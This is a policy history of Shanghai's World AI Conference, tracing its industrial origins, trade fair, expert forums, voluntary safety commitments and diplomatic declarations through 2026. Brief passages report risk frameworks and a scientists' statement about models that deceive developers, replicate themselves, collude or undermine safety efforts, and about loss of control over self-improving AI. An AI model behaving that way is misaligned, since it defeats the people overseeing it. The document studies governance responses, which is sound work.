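# How Shanghai's World AI Conference grew from an industry expo into an AI governance venue

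## How the conference began and what its trade fair does

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual event on artificial intelligence in Shanghai. Chinese ministries, national science bodies and the city government have held it since 2018. Part of it is a trade fair where companies show robots, chips and software, and part is a programme of expert forums. Since 2024 there has also been a diplomatic part, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. ("Governance" here means the rules, standards and institutions through which governments and others try to steer the making and use of AI.)

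Shanghai's World AI Conference grew out of industrial policy and is five years older than the separate series of AI summits that other governments began in 2023. Those summits have so far met at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Shanghai added its diplomatic meeting eight months after Bletchley Park, which may make it look like a response to the summits.

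### From a national plan to a city conference

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls "seminal". As summarised in Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), the plan aimed for AI to become a new source of economic growth by 2020 and an integral part of the economy by 2025, and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also covered standards and regulation, as something a leading AI country would need. That August, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) noted that "flashy conferences on AI" had already become commonplace in the country's leading cities.

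Shanghai responded to the national plan with "implementing opinions" dated 26 October 2017, the kind of document in which a Chinese city sets out what it will do itself. In them, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2017) set a target of more than 100 billion yuan for the local AI industry by 2020, with separate targets of 20 or 30 billion yuan each for smart driving, robots, hardware, software and chips. China Daily's *Shanghai positions itself as nation's AI hub* (2017) put the total at about $15 billion and counted 21 measures. The call to hold high-end global AI conferences takes up half a line in a passage on helping companies grow, next to a proposal for an industry alliance. In a different passage, on support services such as standards and computing power, the city promised research on ethics, legal safeguards and social problems, but nothing in the document connects the conference with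 that research.

The city held a precursor the same year, the Global (Shanghai) AI Innovation Summit, with Xuhui, the riverside district that later hosted the first WAIC. In a later development plan on the Shanghai Municipal Government website, Xuhui's planners describe high-end fairs and forums as an "amplifier" for the district's investment climate. The city's industry department took on the work of organizing WAIC. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018), a short description of one office's duties, lists the conference alongside AI policy, major projects and industrial development.

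Deputy mayor Wu Qing presented the plans for the conference on 4 July 2018, with the State Council's approval. TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018) lists the guiding words as "High-end, Internationalized, Professionalized and Marketable". The organizers had already launched contests in driverless vehicles, medical AI, robots and human-computer interaction, and they announced the SAIL (Shanghai AI Leader) award for the project with the best quality and the most valuable application.

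The first conference ran from 17 to 19 September 2018 and had seven co-sponsors:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the Shanghai city government

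The foreign ministry was not among the Shanghai conference's six national sponsors. Less than a month before the conference, Chongqing had opened the Smart China Expo, which had a similar format of meetings, an exhibition and a competition. Four of those sponsors also backed the Chongqing fair, according to Li's *Smart China Expo* (2019).

The conference drew considerable attention from China's top leaders. Vice Premier Liu He spoke at the opening, and Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary and later China's premier, read out a letter from Xi Jinping. According to the English version in *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2018), Xi wrote that countries had to cooperate on the new issues AI raised "in terms of law, security, employment, ethics and government governance", and offered to work with them on technology,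 data sharing and markets. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) reports that Liu took up both themes, covering cross-border work on ethical and legal questions as well as more original research and better protection of intellectual property.

Speakers discussed governance from the first morning of the first conference, where specialists also issued an initiative on AI safety. Governments did not hold a formal meeting there until 2024.

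The second edition, in August 2019, tied the conference more firmly to the city's industrial programme when Shanghai unveiled an action plan for 2019–2021 at the closing ceremony. Xinhua's *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019) reported that the city would pay 30 percent of the investment in key AI projects, up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) each, and that a new fund with an initial target of 10 billion yuan would back future ones. The planners made WAIC one of several "hub-type innovation platforms", which were to "organize and gather global innovation resources" (quoted in Thome). That meant bringing companies, researchers and investors from China and abroad to one place, in the hope that some of them would stay.

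### How the fair works

Donghao Lansheng, a listed exhibition company controlled by the city, runs WAIC. According to its annual report, 东浩兰生会展集团's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the company's events earn money from booths, tickets, advertising and sponsorship. The company also runs marathons, a pet fair and a trade show for sign printing. In 2025 WAIC drew 355,000 visits, more than any of the company's other exhibitions, although the pet fair took up more floor space. Management now wants to turn WAIC into a year-round business.

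The conference also receives public money, and the Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau recorded spending of 146.87 million yuan on the 2018 to 2021 editions. Its evaluators rated the project "good" but found that the contracts lacked clear criteria for judging the work. They also found that the city relied on audit and summary reports and did not check in enough detail how the contractors had spent the money.

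China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) describes four pavilions at the 2025 exhibition. One covered core technology, meaning large AI models, chips and data platforms. Another showed uses of AI in industry, finance, driving and city management, and a third held humanoid robots and other devices. The organizers set aside the fourth for introducing start-ups to investors and suppliers to customers. Some exhibits are meant to entertain visitors. A photograph in China Daily's *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025) shows a surgical robot peeling a raw quail egg without breaking the membrane.

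Companies also time product launches for the fair. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported 351 global debuts among 4,486 exhibits in 2026, compared with 50 launches among about 1,500 products in 2024.

WAIC Connect matches buyers and sellers of AI products. Organizations that want to buy send procurement groups with lists of what they need, and the organizers put them in touch with suppliers. In 2024, 132 groups made 126 requests with an estimated value of 15 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024). In 2025, 156 groups came from more than ten countries, including Britain, Spain and Jordan, and the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted over 300 requests. *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (Zhu, 2025) put that year's "intended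 purchase amount" at 16.2 billion yuan. For 2026, the organizers added 63 "application scenarios" to the programme, which are practical settings where an industry has a use for AI and wants a supplier, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026).

The conference's start-up programme, WAIC Future Tech, runs year-round and supported more than 500 young companies in its first two years. At the 2025 fair, more than 200 start-up projects made pitches, and over a hundred investment firms attended. Yicai Global's *USD2.3 Billion of Deals Are Inked at WAIC 2025 in Shanghai* (2025) reported 2,000 "effective connections" between start-ups and investors, a figure that does not show how many led to funding.

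Separately from purchases, companies and the city sign investment agreements for large AI projects in Shanghai at the closing ceremony. The 32 projects signed in 2026 covered computing infrastructure, AI agents, robotics and AI for science, with a total investment of more than 40.9 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). It is hard to know how much of this investment results from the fair, because projects of this size take long preparation and the parties may wait to sign until the closing ceremony.

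For the city, the fair is mainly a way to attract investment and people. In Belt and Road Portal's *Fruitful results seen at 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022), a Shanghai official called its effect on business and talent "remarkable" and pointed out that the city's AI industry had grown from 134 billion yuan in 2018 to 305.6 billion in 2021. But Shanghai was also subsidizing AI projects directly in those years, and the official did not show how much of the growth came from the fair.

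Exhibitors get publicity, customers and sometimes capital. In the finance bureau's evaluation of the first four editions, more than 95 percent of exhibitors were satisfied overall. Fewer, 90.2 percent, were satisfied with the conference as a way to find potential sales, which is presumably why many of them came.

In 2019, to attract attention to the conference, the organizers had Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, debate the future of AI with Elon Musk of Tesla. The two agreed on only a few topics, such as population. The debate made the conference known well beyond the industry. In 2020, when the pandemic forced most of the programme online, the organizers held a "cloud summit" and reported more than 250 million online views.

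### Growth before and after 2024

The table compares the first edition with the three that have included the High-Level Meeting. A dash means the sources in the last column give no figure.

| Year | People on site | Companies | Floor area (m²) | Intended purchases (yuan) | Investment projects (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72,000 "guests" | 200+ (forums and exhibition) | – | – | – | China Daily; Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
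| 2024 | 300,000+ | 500+ | 52,000+ | 15 billion | 24 projects, 40 billion+ | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce |
| 2025 | 350,000+ | 800+ | 70,000+ | 16.2 billion | 32 projects, 45 billion+ | Zhu; Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality |
| 2026 | 400,000+ | 1,117 | 100,000+ | 20.36 billion | 32 projects, 40.9 billion+ | China Daily |

These are all the organizers' own numbers, repeated by city offices and Chinese media, and some measure different things. The 72,000 "guests" of 2018 were probably only some of the people who attended. The finance bureau gives more than 500,000 attendances across the first four editions, and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021) claimed 140,000 for 2021. If only 72,000 people had come in 2018, that would leave almost 290,000 for 2019 and the mostly online edition of 2020.

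The later figures are more likely to count visits than people. The commerce commission wrote of 300,000 "visitors" in 2024, but the text of SHINE's *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024) says "visits", and someone who comes on three days can be counted three times. Online views (2 billion in 2024, more than 3 billion in 2026) are a separate measure. Zhu (2023), in *WAIC closes with milestone project signings*, reported that the organizers' 1.07 billion views in 2023 were of WAIC as a topic, which indicates little about how many people watched a session.

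The purchase figures need the most care because they count "intended purchases", not completed sales. These are what buyers said they meant to spend, or what someone estimated their requests to be worth. The organizers' closing figures do not include a later tally of what the buyers bought.

Even so, the trend is clear enough, because the organizers have published the same kinds of figures for several years. In 2023, the last edition without the High-Level Meeting, the fair had just over 400 companies on 50,000 square metres and some 177,000 visits. *World AI conference concludes in Shanghai with fruitful results* (CGTN, 2023) reports 11 billion yuan of intended purchases that year. Visits rose by about 70 percent in 2024, less than the "nearly doubling" the commerce commission claimed, while the floor area hardly changed. By 2025 the fair filled all 70,000 square metres of its main hall,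 and in 2026 the programme spread over three parts of the city. Only the investment total did not keep growing, as it rose in 2025 and fell back in 2026.

The trade fair kept growing after the organizers added governance to the conference in 2024, so the diplomats did not displace the exhibitors. The growth can't be credited to the diplomats either, because the exhibition had already expanded from 324 companies in 2021 to more than 400 in 2023, and the AI boom since then would have enlarged the fair anyway.

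## How expert forums and safety pledges entered the programme

WAIC's organizers planned 100 expert forums for 2025, according to China Daily (2025), and the Shanghai Municipal Government counted nearly 160 in 2026. Sixth Tone reported in *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* that uses of AI were the most common subject that year, followed by computing power. Governance and safety make up a much smaller part of the programme.

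### Who hosts a forum and what a host can publish

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes a 2025 programme in which three sessions rank above the others: the Main Forum, which continues the opening ceremony and is backed by several ministries, and two plenary sessions on the first day. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety, also hosts a forum at WAIC, so some of what it reports is its own work. One plenary dealt with scientific frontiers and the other with development and safety. In 2024, the three main forums covered global AI governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers.

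Universities, research institutes and companies host many of the smaller forums, often together. In 2025 Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance held its session on Alibaba's premises in Xuhui. The session was still part of the official programme, according to the institute's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). A Shanghai research institute organized a 2026 forum on standards, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute hosted it, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai*.

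Hosts use their forums to present their own work. In July 2026 Fudan University and its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance held a forum on governance and sustainable development, with Alibaba's cloud business as co-organizer. An Alibaba executive presented the security practices of Qoder, an Alibaba product. The center also released an index that ranks AI governance in 40 economies, a new version of its software for ethics reviews, and a journal. The center's account of the day, *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), describes these "achievements" as making "their debut at WAIC".

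A text usually becomes a "WAIC outcome" when a host writes it, presents it at its own session and afterwards describes it as a result of the conference. China Daily's *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (2025) used the term "key outcomes" for a map of the world's AI rules and a research platform. Both came from a forum that the China University of Political Science and Law co-hosted, and no government had to adopt either one.

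Some texts do have ministry backing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology helped guide a 2026 action plan on AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Even that plan leaves each country to act "in light of" its own conditions. Readers can therefore infer very little about a text's authority from the word "outcome", so it is always worth checking who wrote the text.

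### The 2018 safety initiative and the editions after it

The first such text on safety dates from 18 September 2018, the second day of the first conference, when industry experts and academicians presented the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development. They called for risk assessment and security oversight of "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines" (He, 2018, *Security paramount in AI field*). People could have less control over an AI system that makes itself more capable or copies itself. The experts also wanted clear legal responsibility for each use of AI, privacy protection, fair algorithms, and efforts to keep military misuse from threatening peace.

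The forum that issued the initiative spent much of its time on more immediate problems. As the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2018) reported, AI systems need large amounts of data, and collecting it exposes people's private lives. Algorithms are hard to audit because companies keep them secret and even their programmers can't always explain a decision. When a machine causes damage, either its owner or its developer might be liable. The newspaper also set out the argument that any country that slowed down to protect jobs would fall dangerously behind its rivals. The initiative's drafters acknowledged that they did not yet know how to deal with these problems.

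A day later, more than 250 people, many of them lawyers and legal scholars, attended a seminar on AI and the rule of law, where a deputy mayor spoke. The seminar produced a second "Shanghai initiative". Like the first, it was an appeal by experts and had no legal force.

In 2019 the more substantial texts were issued outside the conference. In June a national expert committee published eight principles for "responsible AI", which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English. On 2 July a new expert committee advising the city on AI security issued an initiative with almost the same name as the one from 2018. Its headings included responsibility, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use, so it was probably a reworking of the earlier text. The committee also began collecting examples of good security practice from around the world and planned to announce the results at WAIC, according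 to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). At the conference, the Shanghai Law Society released a "blue book" on AI and the rule of law. Shanghai Daily's *世界人工智能大会探讨AI法治建设* (2019) describes it as a survey of recent laws and cases, which the society hoped would encourage legislation.

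Company heads took up the subject in 2020, in speeches that committed no one to any action. Yin Qi, chief executive of the facial-recognition company Megvii, compared unresolved conflicts between AI, ethics and the law to "time bombs" that could destroy a business, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). Yin said that when Megvii brought face recognition into finance five years earlier, it had no standards to follow and developed the technology and its governance at the same time. He said the company now needed national rules on who owns facial data. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, called for cooperation between countries.

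Tsinghua's institute held its first WAIC forum in 2023 and has returned every year since. Other hosts probably issued their own texts between 2021 and 2023, since forums can easily do so.

### Frontier AI reaches the main stage

By 2024, several forums were dealing with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. At one forum on the opening day, experts discussed how countries could cooperate to prevent the "extreme risks" of rapid AI development (Wenhui Bao, 2024). The next day, Concordia AI hosted a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum with speakers from China, the United States, France, Singapore and elsewhere.

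A deputy secretary-general of the city government opened Concordia's forum. The speakers agreed that existing ways of making models safe were inadequate, but they differed on what to do. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua wanted developers to put 10 percent of AI research and development into safety, while Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University favoured one third. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance at the same rate as capability, so that plotting one against the other gives a line at 45 degrees. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that China and the United States should each work on safety "in parallel" and let their experts compare notes, because an agreement between leaders might take too long.

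Concordia counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The subject therefore hardly grew as a share of the programme, but it became more prominent on 26 July 2025, when a plenary was explicitly about safety for the first time.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organized that plenary. Launched in Paris that February, CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body that tests AI models and helps write standards. At the time, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

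At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the state planning agency, said that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia considered the warning significant because CAICT helps test models and advise on policy.

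The same day, in the Main Forum, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning raised a concern from the 2018 initiative. Zheng argued that AI was beginning to improve itself and, once it controlled its own training, could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Researchers call this loss of control. Zheng had briefed China's top leaders on AI in April but had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

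### What the companies promised

Yu and representatives of other CnAISDA members also used the plenary to release the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which revises voluntary commitments from December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarizes the earlier version, which an industry alliance published with 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. AI Frontiers found that version very close to the commitments AI developers had made at the Seoul summit that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments.

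In the full text, which Secrss reposted from CAICT, companies promise to:

1. appoint someone to be responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team and define their own risk baselines
2. have testers attack each model to find its weaknesses before they release or update it
3. protect training data from tampering and keep users' data private
4. monitor their hardware and software, test them for security holes and prepare for incidents
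5. tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it may carry
6. do research on frontier safety and assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings
7. take part in international exchanges on safety and help close the gap in AI skills

The first five are unchanged from 2024. The sixth, which used to cover only research, now also covers misuse, and the seventh is entirely new.

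These promises are quite loose. Companies choose their own baselines, don't have to hold a model back at any level of danger, and face no penalty for breaking a promise. The sixth commitment does not name the misuse it is meant to prevent, although Yu named four kinds of weapon at the same session.

Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined in 2025. Concordia added these five to the original 17, which would make 22. But AI Frontiers counted DeepSeek, one of China's best-known model developers, among the 2024 signatories and found it "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The list may have carried over the old names without each company signing the new text.

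In 2025 there was little evidence of how well the companies were keeping their commitments. CAICT had collected 43 examples of how signatories put them into practice, but Concordia found the examples too generic to show what any one company does. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

### A risk framework and a scientists' statement

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a much more specific document during the same conference, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Zhou announced this guideline for developers of general-purpose models in a keynote at the other plenary, on scientific frontiers. Under the framework, developers identify the severe risks a model could pose, set thresholds for them, test the model, compare the results with the thresholds, and then reduce the risks and decide who is accountable. Each threshold is either an early warning indicator,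 which shows that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, or a red line, which the model must not cross.

The framework lists risks that the company commitments leave unspecified, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and models that deceive their developers, replicate themselves, collude with one another or carry out AI research without control. In a companion report, the laboratory and its partners tested 18 leading models for signs that they had reached any of the thresholds. AI Frontiers noted that the testers used software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and considered the work a significant step for China, where such testing was still far less developed than in Britain or the United States. The framework is not binding on any company. It was written by a laboratory that builds models and an organization that promotes safety, and neither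 can make Alibaba or DeepSeek follow it.

The "Shanghai Consensus" came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada began in 2023. It was never part of the WAIC programme. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before WAIC opened. The participants called on frontier developers to give assurances that their systems are safe, on the world to commit to verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and on funders to invest in systems that are safe by design. In earlier statements they had mostly described the danger as a future one, but this time they wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

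Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement, as did Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying, all leading figures in CnAISDA, also signed. Some people were therefore active both in the official programme and in events alongside it. Scientists could sign stronger language at a private meeting than companies accepted at the plenary, but they spoke only for themselves.

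### AI agents and two views of safety in 2026

In July 2026 the discussion moved to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended several of the smaller forums and described them in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the conference. Speakers debated whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry an identity number for monitoring from factory to scrapyard. They also discussed data protection law, which relies on people consenting to a stated use of their data. That requirement is hard to apply when an agent determines which data it needs.

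Tsinghua's forum released version 1.0 of an Agent Safety Governance Framework, which is meant to help assess what AI agents can do and classify the threats they pose. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) lists this university proposal with the day's other launches, including a rating scheme for AI safety in cars. Tse told Sixth Tone that many experts at the forums feared threats were growing faster than society's defences, especially in cybersecurity.

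CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue with more than 70 participants on 18 July. Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The dialogue took place during WAIC but was not necessarily part of the official programme.

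Two visitors came away with very different impressions of how seriously China takes such risks. Both wrote for the Asia Society, an American institution, in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China's technology policy who had also attended in 2025, spoke on a panel at Tsinghua's forum and joined closed-door meetings. He saw a growing network of safety evaluators, in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and a Beijing institute under the researcher Zeng Yi work out which risks to test for. He thinks China has largely settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions.

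People at AI companies and contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that they saw safety mainly as control of information, which means keeping a model's output within the state's content rules. Companies generally treated safety as a compliance matter and already found the rules burdensome. Graylin found that they paid little attention to weapons risks, and that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". Several people added that American limits on chip exports make safety worse, since developers short of computing power will cut corners. They may be right, but Chinese companies also have an obvious interest in making that argument.

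Both accounts can be true because they mostly describe different groups. Triolo was writing about institutions that study and test models, and Graylin about companies that build and sell them. Graylin also mentions that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions. Neither carried out a survey, and someone who spends the week at governance panels will meet more people who care about governance.

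Commentators disagree more about the government's intentions. Triolo took Xi Jinping's remarks on safety in the opening speech as a sign that official thinking was changing, whereas Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress with the authorities. Arcesati noted that Xi had used the term "loss of control" but thought it unclear whether China's leaders meant the same thing by it as safety researchers elsewhere.

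A good test would be whether the evaluators can delay or change a model's release. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has the legal authority to demand access to other companies' models before release, or that regulators automatically take its findings into account. The laboratory also develops models itself, so it would be judging its competitors. Until that changes, Graylin's account is probably the better guide to how Chinese companies decide what to release.

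## How governments joined from 2024 and what they produced

The host of an expert forum can publish a text without asking any government. Ministers and other officials attend the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance on behalf of their countries, but those countries mostly did not agree to the documents that came out of it. Of the main documents since 2024, governments have signed only the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

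| Year | Most senior Chinese speaker | Diplomatic meeting | Main document | Who issued it | State signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Ministerial roundtable, more than 30 countries | Shanghai Declaration, 5 parts | The conference | None |
| 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Second ministerial meeting, more than 30 countries | Action Plan, 13 points | The conference | None |
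| 2026 | President Xi Jinping | High-Level Meeting, about 80 countries and international organizations | Chair's Statement, 15 points | The Chinese chair | None |
| 2026 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | Signing ceremony on the eve of the conference | Agreement establishing WAICO | The signing governments | 29 on 16 July, 38 by November |

### The Foreign Ministry becomes a host

The national bodies that sponsored the 2018 conference oversaw planning, technology, the internet and science. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry became a host for the first time, and the event took its current name, the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The education ministry and the regulator of China's central state-owned companies were also hosts that year, but the Foreign Ministry mattered most in practice because it can invite other governments through its embassies and treat their visits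 as state business, which a city's industry department can't easily do.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs built on an existing event. Sun Xiaobo, its coordinator for AI affairs, later said that China had created a platform for international exchange "on the basis of the World AI Conference", according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Li Qiang, who had read out Xi's letter in 2018 as the city's party secretary, returned on 4 July 2024 as premier to open the conference. Representatives of more than 30 countries met for a ministerial roundtable, and the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The full text, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has five parts:

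1. On development, the drafters want countries to share research resources, distribute AI infrastructure fairly and avoid "technical barriers".
2. On safety, they favour AI that people can review, monitor and trace, with tests that depend on how risky a system is. They also want joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists.
3. On governance, they support a worldwide mechanism with the United Nations as its "main channel" and a stronger voice for developing countries.
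4. On public participation, they propose consultations, surveys and education about AI.
5. On well-being, they recommend AI for health care, schools, care of the elderly and environmental protection.

Much of this comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's own position that Xi announced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The Initiative gives equal weight to development and security and calls for countries to reach agreement through dialogue, according to the text that China (2025) sent to a UN commission on science and technology two years later. Both documents include risk-based testing, ethics reviews, equal rights to develop AI and more influence for developing countries.

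The Declaration is milder in tone than the Initiative, in which China also objected to exclusive groups of countries and to "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that Chinese officials use for sanctions and export controls such as the American limits on chips. The Declaration keeps only general objections to technical barriers and to "discriminatory and exclusive data training", presumably so that foreign guests could hear it without embarrassment. It also leaves out frontier AI and contains nothing as specific as the oversight of machines that improve or copy themselves, which experts at the first conference had already asked for.

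The Declaration has no list of signatories, names no country or delegation, and never explains who "we" are. Some accounts say that countries signed it, an easy mistake to make because many of its sentences begin with "we agree" or "we will". In its last paragraph, the Declaration looks forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already signed it. It is best read as a statement by the conference that does not bind the countries that attended.

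In the same week as the Shanghai conference, on 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly in New York adopted without a vote a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building, which means training, computing power, data and other help that lets poorer countries develop and use AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states either, but UN members could negotiate the wording and object to it, and the guests in Shanghai had no comparable procedure.

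### An action plan without anyone to carry it out

Li Qiang opened the conference again on 26 July 2025, and the organizers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Its 13 points cover innovation, the use of AI in industry, digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and the public sector, among other subjects. One point is devoted to safety, and under it countries would cooperate on testing AI systems for risks, share information about threats and set up ways to respond to emergencies.

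The Global AI Governance Action Plan also includes a point on open source, the practice of publishing software or AI models so that others can use and change them. It proposes cross-border open-source communities and platforms, which would lower the cost of entry and save developers from paying for the same work twice. The proposal also suits China's industry, because Chinese companies have released many of the world's most widely used open models.

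These ideas are more practical than those in the Declaration. Governments already share information about threats in cybersecurity, for example. But somebody has to collect the reports, decide who may see them and protect companies' secrets. Concordia AI objected that the plan did not name a body to carry it out. The plan also had no deadlines, and no state signed it.

The second ministerial meeting took place during the same conference. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained another proposal from Li's speech, a world organization for AI cooperation, to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Germany, South Korea and Qatar. Ma said China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. The organization could in principle be the missing body, although the Action Plan did not give it that role.

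### Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement in 2026

Xi attended for the first time in July 2026. Kazakhstan's president, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also came. The organizers counted participants from more than 100 countries and international organizations at the conference, but that total includes business leaders and scholars. Representatives of about 80 countries and organizations attended the High-Level Meeting on 18 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

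Xi discussed AI under four headings: development, security, civilization and governance. He also made offers whose delivery other governments can check. According to Caixin Global's summary, China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also install an AI severe-weather warning system in 30 countries.

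The passage on safety attracted more attention from foreign specialists because Xi used the Chinese term for "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes that Xi had given a similar warning in January about future technologies in general, but this was the first known time he applied it to AI. She says the warning is hard to interpret because Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which may mean politically reliable, secure against hackers or made in China.

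Xi also separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. Arcesati thinks this could mean he is worried about flaws in the design of the models, which would bring him closer to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. An essay published a day earlier in the party's main theory journal suggests a broader concern with people keeping their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech is followed by more technical research on safety or just tighter regulation.

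Two other contributors to the DigiChina collection saw a change in priorities. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks, often in a single catch-all sentence, but Xi had now given it a prominent place. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If Schaefer is right, China's safety evaluators could gain some of the authority they have lacked, which the speech alone did not give them.

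The meeting's own text has the same limits as its predecessors. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, and diplomats often choose this form when they can't get every delegation to approve a text line by line, or don't want to try. No other state has to consent, so a foreign official who disagreed with one of the 2026 statement's 15 points had nothing to sign or refuse. The introduction to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* uses "the Conference", rather than any country, as the subject when it notes, recognizes or calls for something.

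The statement still shows what China wanted to put forward. Four of its 15 points concern safety and security. In one, the chair asked the world's leading AI companies to develop models "with prudence" and build in guardrails, because frontier AI could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport. In another, the chair proposed clear limits on what AI agents may decide and ways to trace what they have done. The chair also called for AI that "always remains under human control" and for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale".

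The language on control has become stronger since 2024, when the Shanghai Declaration called only for human "decision-making and supervision". But the chair did not set a level of danger at which a company should stop, or suggest who would judge whether the company had been prudent. Other points have little to do with safety and cover the energy use of data centres, property rights in data, trade rules for AI, and a "token economy" built on language models and agents (a token is the small unit of text that such models process).

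Chinese agencies published their own proposals around the conference, which other countries are free to adopt or ignore. The state planning agency released an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, in which it promised to contribute scientific "public goods" to the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). The internet regulator released an initiative on governing AI agents, with a section on respecting different countries' models of governance.

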